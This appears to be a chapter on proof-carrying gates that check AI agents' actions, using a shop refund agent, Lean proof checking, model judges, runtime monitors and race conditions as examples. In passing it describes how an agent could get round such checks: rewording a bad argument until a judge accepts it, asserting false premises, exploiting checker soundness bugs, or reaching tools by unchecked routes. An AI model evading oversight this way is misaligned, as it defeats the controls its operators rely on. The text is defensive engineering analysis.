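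Another command, `native_decide`, saves time by compiling a calculation and running it as an ordinary program. The kernel accepts the answer without repeating the calculation, so the compiler becomes part of the trusted base. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), a mathematical proof that needed a huge computer search, shows how this can go wrong. Lean finds the compiled code by name and doesn't check that it matches the current definition. The researchers used leftover code from an earlier version of a small test program to make Lean accept a proof of a contradiction. They also produced a second version of their main proof in which the kernel does every calculation.

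In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that it was not a kernel soundness issue. A gate that relied on the tick marks on a programmer's screen would still have accepted the "proof".

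#### Strengthening a Lean gate

A gate that uses Lean should therefore take only the finished proof from the agent and run none of the agent's code next to the kernel. It should check the proof in a separate process, against a statement it wrote itself, and allow only a short list of axioms. Comparator does most of this and also forbids `native_decide`. Rute (2025) argued in a discussion among Lean users that people should be able to rely on such a tool for AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for prize money, and that a failure in the tool should count as a kernel bug even if the fault is technically outside the kernel.

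The gate can also reject submissions that Lean would accept. A proof that a hotel fits a budget doesn't need to define new data types, and the Collatz exploit depended on defining one. Rejecting every submission that defines one excludes a few unusual proofs, but it also keeps submissions from reaching some of the kernel's most complicated code.

Researchers are also trying to prove that the checker itself is correct. Ordinary testing is a weak defence because, as Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean* (2024), soundness bugs usually occur where the developer never considered the possible error. The Lean4Lean project has rewritten Lean's checker in Lean so that people can verify it there. Carneiro reports that this work has already uncovered one soundness bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares independent checkers on a shared set of tests and asks for more examples of proofs that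 a checker should reject.

Even with a perfect kernel, the logic remains part of the trusted base. For many safety claims, the logic only has to be consistent, meaning that it can't prove a contradiction. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* gives the argument for claims that a property holds in every case, where a program can check each case. If such a claim were false, some case would violate it, and the logic could prove the violation by calculation. Proving the claim as well would be a contradiction, so a consistent logic can't prove a false claim of this kind. Few experts worry that Lean's theory is inconsistent, and on the evidence of 2026, a company should worry far more about the program that implements it.

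### Asking a model to judge the steps

Some reasons won't fit any of these formal languages. Suppose Ines writes that her kettle "stopped heating after a week", and the agent wants to treat it as faulty. It could give its argument in numbered English steps, each supported by a quotation, a calculation or a fact from the case, and a second model could judge each step:

1. The handbook says that a defective heating element is a fault. (quotation)
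2. Ines says the kettle stopped heating. (her email)
3. The heating element is defective. (from 2)
4. The kettle is faulty. (from 1 and 3)

Checking each step separately is better than asking the model whether the whole argument is convincing. A program can check that the quotation in step 1 is in the handbook. Step 3 depends on an unstated premise, that nothing else, such as limescale or a dead socket, stopped the kettle. This gap is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph, but a judge that looks at step 3 on its own has a good chance of noticing it.

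However, a derivation in English loses the refund checker's guarantee that its lines are true if the facts and rules are. That guarantee depends on every step following from a rule with an exact meaning, and an English word can change its meaning between steps. In one step, "delivered" might mean that the parcel reached the courier's depot, and in the next that Ines received it, yet each step could look fine separately. A judge that reads only one step at a time may be worse at spotting this than one that reads the whole argument.

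The agent can also keep rewording a bad argument until the judge accepts it. If the judge wrongly accepts a bad argument 5% of the time, and each new wording gets an independent verdict, an agent with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The refund checker would refuse a payment of 60 on all 20 attempts. The shop can reduce the problem by keeping the first verdict, as the Airlock does with hotel ratings, and by reopening the case only when there is new evidence.

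As with a "reasonable excuse", the judge should settle only what the formal rules can't. In the kettle case, the judge would decide whether Ines's email and photos show a fault. The gate could record the answer as a fact, with the judge named as its source, then check the dates, the price and the earlier refunds as before.

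## Establishing the facts

Suppose that yesterday a colleague gave Ines 25 in cash for order 17 and forgot to enter it. The ledger still shows earlier refunds of 30, so F6 remains `refunded(17, 30)`. The derivation for a further 40 is unchanged, so the checker accepts every line and the shop repays a total of 95 on an order that cost 80.

The checker worked correctly, but F6 is false. A second checker or a proof in Lean would not catch the error, because each would start from the same 30. The shop therefore has to decide which statements to admit as facts.

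### Five sources

| Source | Example | Should the gate accept it? | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database responsible for the matter | Order 17 cost 80 | Yes, if the gate reads it directly | Someone forgets to make an entry |
| A third party's signed statement | The courier delivered order 17 on 3 March | Yes, on matters the shop leaves to that party | The driver went to the wrong house |
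| A sensor or classifier | A model judges from a photo that a kettle is faulty | Yes, if the shop can bear the known error rate | Poor light, or a doctored photo |
| A prediction from a model of the world | The car will stop before it reaches the one in front | Only with a safety margin and a check that the model still fits | The road is icy |
| The agent's own statement | "The customer confirmed the amount" | No | In any way at all |

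Some database entries create the fact they record. An account has a fraud hold because the fraud team entered one, so the entry can hardly be false. The ledger only describes payments, so it can be incomplete if a colleague hands over cash without recording it. The shop can prevent most of these omissions by making every refund, including cash, go through the program that writes the ledger.

A signature shows that the courier made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the parcel reached Ines. To make its trust in the courier explicit, the shop can store the fact as "the courier says it delivered order 17", using "says" much as Binder does, and add a rule that an order counts as delivered when the courier says so. If one depot turns out to scan parcels before they leave the building, the shop can change the rule for that depot.

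A classifier's error rate among the cases it accepts can be much higher than its overall error rate. Suppose a model recognises 95% of faulty kettles from customers' photos and wrongly classifies 5% of sound ones as faulty. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 concern faulty kettles. The model accepts 190 of these, plus 40 of the 800 claims for sound kettles, so 17% of the claims it accepts are wrong. Customers may also learn which photos get a claim accepted.

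Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) raise the same worry about sensors in *Provably safe systems*, a proposal to control advanced AI through mathematical proof. A hacker could alter the video from a single camera, so the two authors suggest comparing several sensors and having each sign its readings. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 readings, both fail at the same time only once in a million. But fog can obscure the view of two cameras at once, and both would then sign wrong readings.

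The agent's statements are an unsafe source of facts because the agent can see which premises the rule needs and supply them. If the gate accepted `refunded(17, 0)` because the agent asserted it, the agent could repay 80. The assertion could be an honest mistake, since language models get figures wrong and repeat false claims they have read. The same problem arises if the agent can write "customer confirmed 40" in the order's notes and the gate reads them, because the gate then treats the agent's statement as a database record. The gate should therefore have a record of who wrote each entry. F3, the confirmation, should come from a button that Ines presses, not from the agent's summary of the conversation.

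The agent can safely tell the gate where to look, though. If it says the relevant order is number 17, the gate can read the record itself.

### Identifiers that an agent may copy

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, apply this idea to a voice assistant in a car. A language model drafts a reply and some tool calls, and a program called AgentGuardUtil inspects the draft before the driver hears it or the car acts on it. The program runs 25 deterministic checks, which the researchers call gates, using only the conversation, the tool definitions and earlier tool results. If a gate finds a fault, the model has to revise the draft.

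One check collects every identifier in the proposed calls and looks for it in earlier tool results. The assistant can set a route to `loc_lux_222378` only if some tool has already returned that code. This guards against invented identifiers, since language models can easily produce a code that looks right but refers to nothing or to the wrong place.

Another check makes the assistant gather facts before acting. The car's policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the draft turns on the air conditioning and the assistant has not read the window positions, the check holds the call until the assistant reads them. If the readings are 25% for the driver, 100% for the passenger, and 0% and 10% in the back, the program sends back two ready-made calls, one to close each front window, along with the evidence that 25 and 100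 exceed 20.

A reading describes the past, so the program also works out what the draft would change. If the draft opens every window to 50%, the program updates the last reading to match and requires the assistant to close them all. If an action has failed, or has an effect the program can't predict, the program marks the affected values as unknown.

The same approach works for what the assistant says. It can't tell the driver "I have closed all windows" unless the calls that close them are in the record or the draft. It can't say it is unable to check the rear window unless it has tried.

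Bouchekir and colleagues entered the program in a contest based on CAR-bench, a set of test tasks for in-car assistants. It ran on 30 hidden tasks, three times each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the drafting model:

| Share of tasks completed | Single try | At least one of three tries | All three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 60.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| AgentGuardUtil | 66.7% | 80.0% | 53.3% |
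| – tasks where something the assistant needs is unavailable | 90.0% | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| – ordinary tasks under the policy | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| – ambiguous requests | 50.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |

The improvement in the last column is one task out of 30, which could easily be chance. On that measure, the entry was in a three-way tie for ninth place among 21. It also used 362,000 tokens per try, against 82,000 for the baseline, and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2. The breakdown is more informative, showing that the program does best where code can look up the answer and worst on ambiguous requests. Code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but Bouchekir and colleagues point out that it can't determine whether the assistant should have asked.

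A copied identifier can also be the wrong one. A shop agent that has seen orders 17 and 71 can copy either, and a hostile email in its inbox could supply a third identifier. The check proves only that the identifier came from outside the model.

AgentGuardUtil is not fail-closed either. If one of its 25 checks crashes, the program ignores that check, so that a broken check can't block a good draft. After the last permitted round, the model gets one more chance to fix any remaining faults, and the published procedure releases the result without checking it again. That may be reasonable for a contest that scores completed tasks, but on a refund tool it would let through payments that the program had already found faulty.

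### Proofs about moving cars

A car can read its window positions directly, but it has to predict whether it will stop in time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) showed how to prove such a prediction safe and how to notice when it stops being reliable, using a method they called Justified Speculative Control.

They write the model in differential dynamic logic, which combines program steps with differential equations. The statement to prove has the form

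init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe

Here `ctrl` is the controller's choice of action, `plant` is the physics that follows, and the star means the two can repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean "in every state this can lead to". The whole statement means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies `init`, it will be `safe` after any number of rounds.

Their example is adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another without hitting it. Let *v* be the speed at which the gap is closing. If braking reduces *v* by *A* every second, the gap shrinks by a further v²/(2A) before it stops closing. The following car is therefore safe as long as

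gap ≥ v²/(2A)

The controller may always brake. It may speed up only if the car will still have room to brake at its next chance to choose, *T* seconds later. If speeding up increases *v* by *B* every second, the gap shrinks by vT + BT²/2 in that time and the closing speed becomes v + BT. The test is then

gap − vT − BT²/2 ≥ (v + BT)²/(2A)

Suppose A = 4, B = 2 and T = 1, in metres and seconds, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. At 50 metres, the left side is 39 and the right side is 18, so the car may speed up. At 25 metres, the left side is 14 and the right side is still 18, so the car has to brake, which takes only 12.5 metres.

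The proof is by induction and shows that every round preserves the condition "there is enough room to brake". KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof before the car drives. The proof covers every sequence of permitted choices, so a learning program can look for the most efficient one without weakening the guarantee.

#### When reality leaves the model

A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved model into two tests that run while the car is moving. The controller monitor checks whether the model permits the chosen action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the model's equations could have led from the state before the action to the state after it.

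For example, if the car brakes for one second from a gap of 50 metres, the closing speed should fall from 10 to 6 metres per second and the gap should become 50 − 10 + 2 = 42 metres. If the sensors report 40, the model monitor's check fails. The cause may be an icy road, braking by the car in front or a faulty sensor, and the check can't distinguish between them. It also fails only after the two metres have been lost. Real measurements never match the equations exactly, so a practical version needs a tolerance, and the proof has to allow for it.

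While the model monitor passes, the learning program may choose only among actions that the controller monitor permits. Once the model monitor fails, the program may choose any action. A refund gate in the same position would refuse to act, but a moving car can't do nothing. Fulton and Platzer reason that limits derived from a model lose their justification once the model has proved wrong. The program is then "speculating", and the safety theorem no longer applies. The theorem holds only if the model allows the real outcome of every permitted action in every state.

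Fulton and Platzer trained a simple learning program in simulation, then tested it from about 12,800 starting positions. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Simulation | Method | Crashes | Falls too far behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Gap randomly shrinks by 2 units, 5% of the time | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
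| Gap randomly shrinks by 2 units, 5% of the time | Ordinary learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly all when it was slightly wrong. But the monitored car steadily followed the car in front from less than 4% of the starting positions, and lost it from the rest. Ordinary learning did even worse, so the learning program was probably weak, but the result still shows that a proof of safety doesn't make a car useful.

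In another experiment, the program earned a reward for returning to states that the model describes. Crashes fell from 41 to 34 when the disturbance occurred 50% of the time and from 3 to 2 when it occurred 5% of the time, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence that the reward helped.

Later researchers kept the controller monitor. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it without the model monitor, so it has to assume that the model is accurate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives the monitor by a simple rewriting of the text of the controller's specification. In one example, a train may accelerate only if it passes the verified controller's test for accelerating.

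### Certificates written by a language model

Fulton and Platzer had to work out the braking condition themselves. For more complicated systems, finding a condition that every step preserves is often the hardest part of the proof. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find this condition.

Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates are two kinds of certificate for how a system behaves over time. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that acts like height in a valley. If the number never rises as the system moves, the system stays near the bottom, and if it always falls, the system settles there. A barrier certificate defines a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and proves that the system can't cross it. With either kind, checking a few inequalities is enough to establish a claim about infinitely many possible paths.

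One of their examples has a state made up of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a control policy and the barrier

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

W is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, positive inside it and negative outside. The certificate is valid if four statements hold:

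1. The policy never asks for more control than the system has.
2. W is at least 0 in every starting state.
3. W is negative in every unsafe state.
4. Wherever W is 0, the system's motion makes it increase.

The fourth statement means that whenever the system reaches the circle, it is already turning back inwards. SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine and covers an unlimited range of values, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean. Its first two attempts failed, but the third showed that W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The model could write only the proof, which had to pass the same kind of audit as Koomullil's certificates.

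Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 systems, and it verified 81. A single proposal without feedback verified 63, solvers alone verified 57, and Lean alone verified 60. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems that at least one of five earlier methods could handle. Together, the earlier methods verified 19 under their own, sometimes looser, conditions, and 11 of those certificates passed a strict check. The earlier methods also verified two systems that LLM2Cert did not. The 24 systems that LLM2Cert did not verify may still be safe.

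Solvers settled 253 of the 296 statements behind the 81 successes, without producing separate proofs, so they are part of the trusted base. Checking averaged four minutes for systems with non-polynomial equations, which is fast enough to certify a controller in advance but too slow to check each action of a moving machine.

Every certificate applies to the equations as written, with the stated policy and assumptions. If wind pushes a real machine off course, the certificate for the two-number example covers it only within the 0.3 margin. A push that adds a velocity of size *d* can reduce W's rate of increase on the circle by at most 2*d*, so the certificate still holds for any push smaller than 0.15. An engineer can confirm this limit with a line of algebra, but has to measure the wind to know whether its push stays below it.

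### Guarantees about the wider world

Some researchers want to extend this method from cars and machines to almost everything an advanced AI system might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should include too much rather than too little.

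Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and could require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Secure hardware would check the proof before a drone flew or a laboratory machine made DNA. An AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans.

They argue that nothing less than proof is enough. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This doesn't follow, because the missing proof shows only that the property fails in some situation the axioms allow, which may not be the actual one. If the axioms say only that earlier refunds on order 17 were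 between 30 and 60, the shop can't prove that repaying 40 is safe, even if the true figure is 30 and the payment would do no harm.

#### Objections

Andrew Dickson criticized both proposals in a widely discussed post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His central point is that mathematical proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

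Dickson argues that nobody has a good enough model for the harms that worry people most. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

A model also needs starting data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from observations and allow generously for uncertainty. Dickson replies that gathering this data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. For example, the map of a millionth of a human brain that scientists produced in 2024 took years and came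 to 1.4 petabytes of data.

A correct proof about a machine may not apply to the actual machine a buyer has. The buyer would have to confirm that every chip and wire matches the description in the proof, which Dickson thinks would take constant physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its own keys, but they list the theory of such hardware among the unsolved problems.

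In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the DNA proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

#### Replies

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their examples include machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The gate can compare the requested sequence with a list, since it has access to both. The reader is right about this example. But Tegmark and Omohundro's molecule designer would also have to rule out viruses that nobody has designed yet, which the list doesn't contain.

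In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that engineers only have to verify the systems they design to be verifiable, not every possible system. The packet filters showed that this is a good point. He also said that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has models grounded in it. This persuaded fewer people. One commenter said that engineers mostly rely on measurements and on approximations made for a particular purpose, and that nobody has explained the freezing of water from quantum theory without checking against real water.

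Another commenter showed that the problem remains even when every part of the world is software. A program might exchange ordinary messages with a database server on the internet and trigger an unknown bug. A proof that the program harms no other system would need a description of every system it might reach, including those systems' undiscovered bugs.

One answer Dalrymple and colleagues give to the objection that the world is too complex is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee can be weak. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step, it is only 37% after 1,000 steps. The guarantee also depends on an accurate value of ε, which has to be estimated from experience.

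Because people are too complicated to predict, one proposal is to list everything a person might do and prove safety in every case. This avoids false precision, but it can make the system useless. If pedestrians in the model can step into the road at any moment, a car can never prove that driving past one is safe.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. I don't find this convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan and everything that might follow from it. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody can inspect.

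They reply last, and more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then monitor them, as Fulton and Platzer do. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. The backup has to meet fewer safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. For a car in traffic, this seems much better than allowing any action.

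#### Since 2024

Dickson and Omohundro both expected AI to get better at finding proofs, and it has. LLM2Cert's language model repaired Lean proofs that the solvers could not complete. But Cao and colleagues started from equations that somebody had already written, so their results don't show whether anyone can write such equations for a virus or an election.

Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour in advance has theoretical limits as well as practical ones. As part of the argument, Young proves that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. This is less serious for a proof-carrying gate, because the agent can do the hard work of finding the short certificate. The limits Dickson describes are worse, because more computing can't supply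 a missing measurement.

The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Tegmark and Omohundro say that work on provable safety can start before anyone knows how to specify "don't harm humans", because some valuable goals are easy to state, such as keeping people without valid credentials out of a computer. Dickson also wants more verification of code, particularly for power plants and water systems. The evidence so far suggests that proofs about actions are worth having where people have built the environment or can measure it well. I see no sign that they will soon cover harm in general.

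### "Causes harm" as a premise

It is easy to write a rule against harm:

```
may_send(E) ← harmless(E)
```

The derivation for any email E is one line long, and the checker will verify it in microseconds. All the difficulty is in establishing the premise `harmless(E)`. R2 reduces `within_price` to two numbers in the shop's records and the amount of the refund. To reduce `harmless` in the same way, the rule writer would need to know everyone the email might affect, what they would do after reading it, and which results count as harm. And because `harmless(E)` means that the email harms no one, a single overlooked person could make it false.

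Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague predicate, so people will disagree about borderline cases, and that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A rule against only advice the AI *believes* is harmful would avoid the need for that model, but someone would then have to find out what the AI believes. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal cases but stop matching it once a capable system starts optimising for the substitute.

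The shop could let a classifier decide whether each email is harmless, but the protection would then be only as good as the classifier.

Suppose a man who shares an account with his former wife asks the agent to resend an invoice for something she ordered. The invoice shows her new address, and she has moved to get away from him. The shop's records correctly list him as an account holder, and its rule allows account holders to receive invoices, so the derivation is valid and every fact in it is true. Nothing in the database would let a program conclude that the email is dangerous. The shop could add a rule that hides any address entered by a different account holder, since the gate can check who entered it. That rule would have protected her, but only if someone had thought of this danger beforehand.

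## Making the verdict binding, and what it can then enforce

A correct verdict on true facts has no effect by itself. If the gate refuses Ines a refund of 60 but the agent can reach the payment system another way, she may still get the money. A verdict is binding if four conditions hold: every consequential action goes through the gate, the agent cannot alter the gate, refusal is the default, and the action that runs is the one the gate checked.

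Most of this advice is old. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to protected data, resists tampering, and is small enough to test and analyse in full. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents.

### Meeting the four conditions

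To send every consequential action through the gate, the shop needs to list the tools that can move money or goods, including those for store credit, discount codes and replacement orders. Only the gate should have the passwords for those tools. In FORGE, the system that applies Datalog rules to an agent's past actions, the monitor can add a credential to an approved web request on the server, so the agent never has to hold the credential (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*).

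Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, sorts tools into families, such as files, shell commands, network requests, memory and messages to other agents. Each family has a check that other routes to the same effect are closed, and the design's guarantees don't cover any route that stays open. The design also accounts for text that leads to an action later. For example, a customer's words in a case note change nothing by themselves, but if a second agent reads case notes and sends out replacements, that agent's gate must treat the note as untrusted input.

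To keep the agent from altering the gate, the shop can run the gate under a separate account and deny the agent write access to the gate's program, rules, accepted facts and ledger. Bhattarai and Vu add that no language model should take part in the decision. A model reads trusted instructions and untrusted documents as one stream of text, so an attacker can imitate any words that mark a passage as trusted. Their proof that training can never fully solve this problem is only a sketch, and it largely assumes its conclusion. Their advice is still sound, because nobody has shown that training makes a model follow a rule every time.

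Refusal by default has to cover unknown fields, missing records, outdated rules, crashes and timeouts. Refunds therefore stop whenever the gate breaks down, so the shop needs staff who can pay them by hand, under the same rules and with entries in the same ledger.

The last condition fails if the gate and the tool read the same call differently. Suppose the gate reads "40.00" as 40, but the payment tool ignores the decimal point and pays 4,000. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the agent can only choose from a finite list of action types and fill in their inputs. Once the gate allows the action, a trusted program builds the real tool call from the same inputs. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the gate computes a digest, or short fingerprint, of the approved action, the person the agent acts for, the policy version and the state of the data. If any of these has changed when the tool is about to run,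 the fingerprint no longer matches and the action is blocked.

Someone still has to decide which inputs to check. Even a comment field matters if a tool treats a line in it as a command. Santos-Grueiro's audit of the policies written for the design's own tests, which covered 24 tools with 149 input fields, produced 18 findings, nine of them serious. For example, the list of inputs to check omitted some that could change what a tool did.

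### Theorems that follow from their assumptions

Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, turn similar conditions into axioms. In their framework, the agent submits a whole plan, which lists the steps it intends to take and the evidence, approvals and calculations behind them. A separate certifier accepts the plan, rejects it or passes it to a person. What the agent then does is the history. Let P be the set of plans and histories that the policy permits, and C the set of plans that the certifier accepts. The four axioms are:

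1. The policy determines P.
2. The certifier accepts only permitted plans, so C ⊆ P.
3. Only accepted plans run. If plan *p* runs, then *p* ∈ C.
4. The history conforms to the plan, or the system stops, undoes the work or calls a person before anything irreversible happens. Any history that conforms to a permitted plan is also permitted.

The first theorem is that every plan that runs is permitted. If *p* runs, it is in C by axiom 3, and everything in C is in P by axiom 2. The second theorem is that every completed history is permitted. The plan was permitted, by the first theorem, and the history conforms to it, so axiom 4 implies that the history is permitted too.

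The proofs are this short because the axioms already contain the result. The same is true of Bhattarai and Vu's theorem that no model output can make a refused action run. The theorem assumes that the decision program is correct and that every action goes through that program. Ciliberto and colleagues did more work to prove their contract theorems, but they still had to assume that the Airlock runs exactly the call it checked.

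The axioms are more useful as a list of engineering tasks. Axiom 2 requires a checker without soundness bugs, and axiom 3 requires that there be no other route to the tools. Axiom 4 is difficult because plans go out of date and tools don't always behave as documented. In an example from Liu Yanglet and colleagues, a manager approves a payment and the agent then changes the recipient. They recommend tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact plan and to a period of time. If a tool returns something the plan didn't allow for, the system should halt before the next irreversible step.

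Axiom 1 is a very weak requirement, because any policy, however bad, determines some set P. Liu Yanglet and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour certified under a harmful or incomplete policy can itself be harmful.

### Two refunds at the same moment

Order 17 cost 80, and the shop has repaid 30. Ines asks for 40 in the chat window and, while she waits, asks for another 40 by email. She confirms both. Two copies of the agent handle the requests at almost the same time:

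| Step | Chat request | Email request | Total repaid, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads 30 | | 30 |
| 2 | | Gate reads 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 + 40 = 70, accepted | | 30 |
| 4 | | 30 + 40 = 70, accepted | 30 |
| 5 | Shop pays 40 | | 70 |
| 6 | | Shop pays 40 | 110 |

The shop has now repaid 110 on an order that cost 80. Both derivations were valid, every fact was true when the gate read it, and each payment was the one the gate had approved. But by step 6, the fact that earlier refunds came to 30 was out of date. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The inductive proof that no sequence of permitted refunds exceeds the price doesn't rule out this error, because the proof assumes each check accounts for every earlier payment.

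The simplest remedy is to lock order 17, check the refund, pay it and then unlock the order. This works if the payment is just an entry in the shop's own database. A bank transfer can take days, and the shop can't keep the order locked that long.

With a reservation, the gate sets the money aside as soon as it accepts the request. The price rule then counts reserved amounts as well:

```
within_price(O, A) ← price(O, P), refunded(O, R), reserved(O, V),
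                     R + V + A ≤ P
```

The gate has to check this rule and record the reservation in one indivisible step. The chat request passes because 30 + 0 + 40 = 70, which is under the limit of 80, and the gate reserves 40. The gate then refuses the email request because 30 + 40 + 40 = 110, which is over the limit. When the bank confirms the payment, the gate moves the 40 from reserved to refunded. If the bank rejects the payment, the gate deletes the reservation. If the bank doesn't answer, the reservation has to stay until someone finds out what happened, because the payment may have gone through.

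Another remedy gives each order a version number that goes up whenever its record changes. Suppose both requests are approved against version 12. The chat refund changes the record to version 13, so the email approval no longer matches. The gate checks the email request again, finds that 70 + 40 = 110, and refuses. Version 13 must already include the 40 on its way to Ines, so payments through a bank still need a reservation. Versions work best when clashes are rare, because the gate may have to repeat a check many times if the record keeps changing.

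A derivation makes versions easier to use because it lists the facts behind the verdict, so the gate only has to confirm that those facts haven't changed. If an approval depended on the version of the whole database, any sale to any customer would cancel it. The gate also has to recheck any negative premises in the rule, such as the absence of a fraud hold.

A related problem is that the agent may send the same approved call twice, perhaps because the first reply got lost. With single-use approvals, the gate refuses the second call because the first has used up the approval. This alone would not have stopped the shop from paying 110, because the chat request and the email request each had their own approval.

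Santos-Grueiro combines single-use approvals with a record of the state of the data. Each approval is tied to one fingerprint and can carry a budget and an expiry time. Before a tool runs, the gate marks the approval as used in a ledger that behaves as if it handled one request at a time, so two attempts to use the same approval can't both succeed. In a test with 10 kinds of fault and 29 attempts to use approvals, the ledger rejected 19 attempts, classified two as harmless retries, and never admitted the same action twice. The test is small, but further tests with simultaneous requests and crashes also found no approval used twice.

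The ledger controls approvals but not bank transfers. If the connection drops just after the gate sends a payment instruction, the gate can't determine whether Ines was paid. Santos-Grueiro therefore doesn't claim that every outside effect happens exactly once. The usual solution is to attach a unique identifier to each payment and rely on the bank to ignore a second instruction with the same identifier.

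### What a gate can enforce by stopping actions

Even a binding gate with no timing errors can only act on requirements of a certain kind. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a single history as it unfolds and can do nothing except stop it. He showed that every such requirement is a safety property. In this technical sense, a safety property is a requirement whose every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. If P is the set of permitted histories, then for every history *h* outside P:

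some finite beginning of *h* has no continuation in P

"The total repaid never exceeds the price" is a safety property. The payment that takes the total past 80 breaks it, and no later event can undo the violation. "The shop eventually pays every approved refund" is not a safety property, because a shop that hasn't paid yet may still pay later.

The unpaid refund illustrates Schneider's reasoning. The monitor must not interrupt a history that might still turn out well. On any given day, the shop might still pay, so the monitor has to let the history continue. If the shop never pays, the monitor never reaches a point where it can intervene.

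Some safety properties also cannot be enforced. The monitor must be able to compute that the next step would break the requirement, and to prevent that step. A duty to pay within 14 days is a safety property because it fails at a definite point, the end of day 14, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. In 2013, David Basin and colleagues made this precise by distinguishing events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock.

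#### Monitors that hold back or add actions

In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action and let the program carry on, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

Suppose every email that announces a refund must have a matching payment, in either order. An email without a payment isn't yet a violation, since the payment may follow. If a monitor can only stop the agent, stopping it at the email may block a valid refund, and letting the email through risks the payment never following. A monitor that can hold actions back keeps the email until the agent makes the payment, then releases both, so customers never see an announcement without a refund. This works only if the agent can continue before the email goes out. If its next step depends on the customer's reply,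 the agent and the monitor will wait for each other indefinitely.

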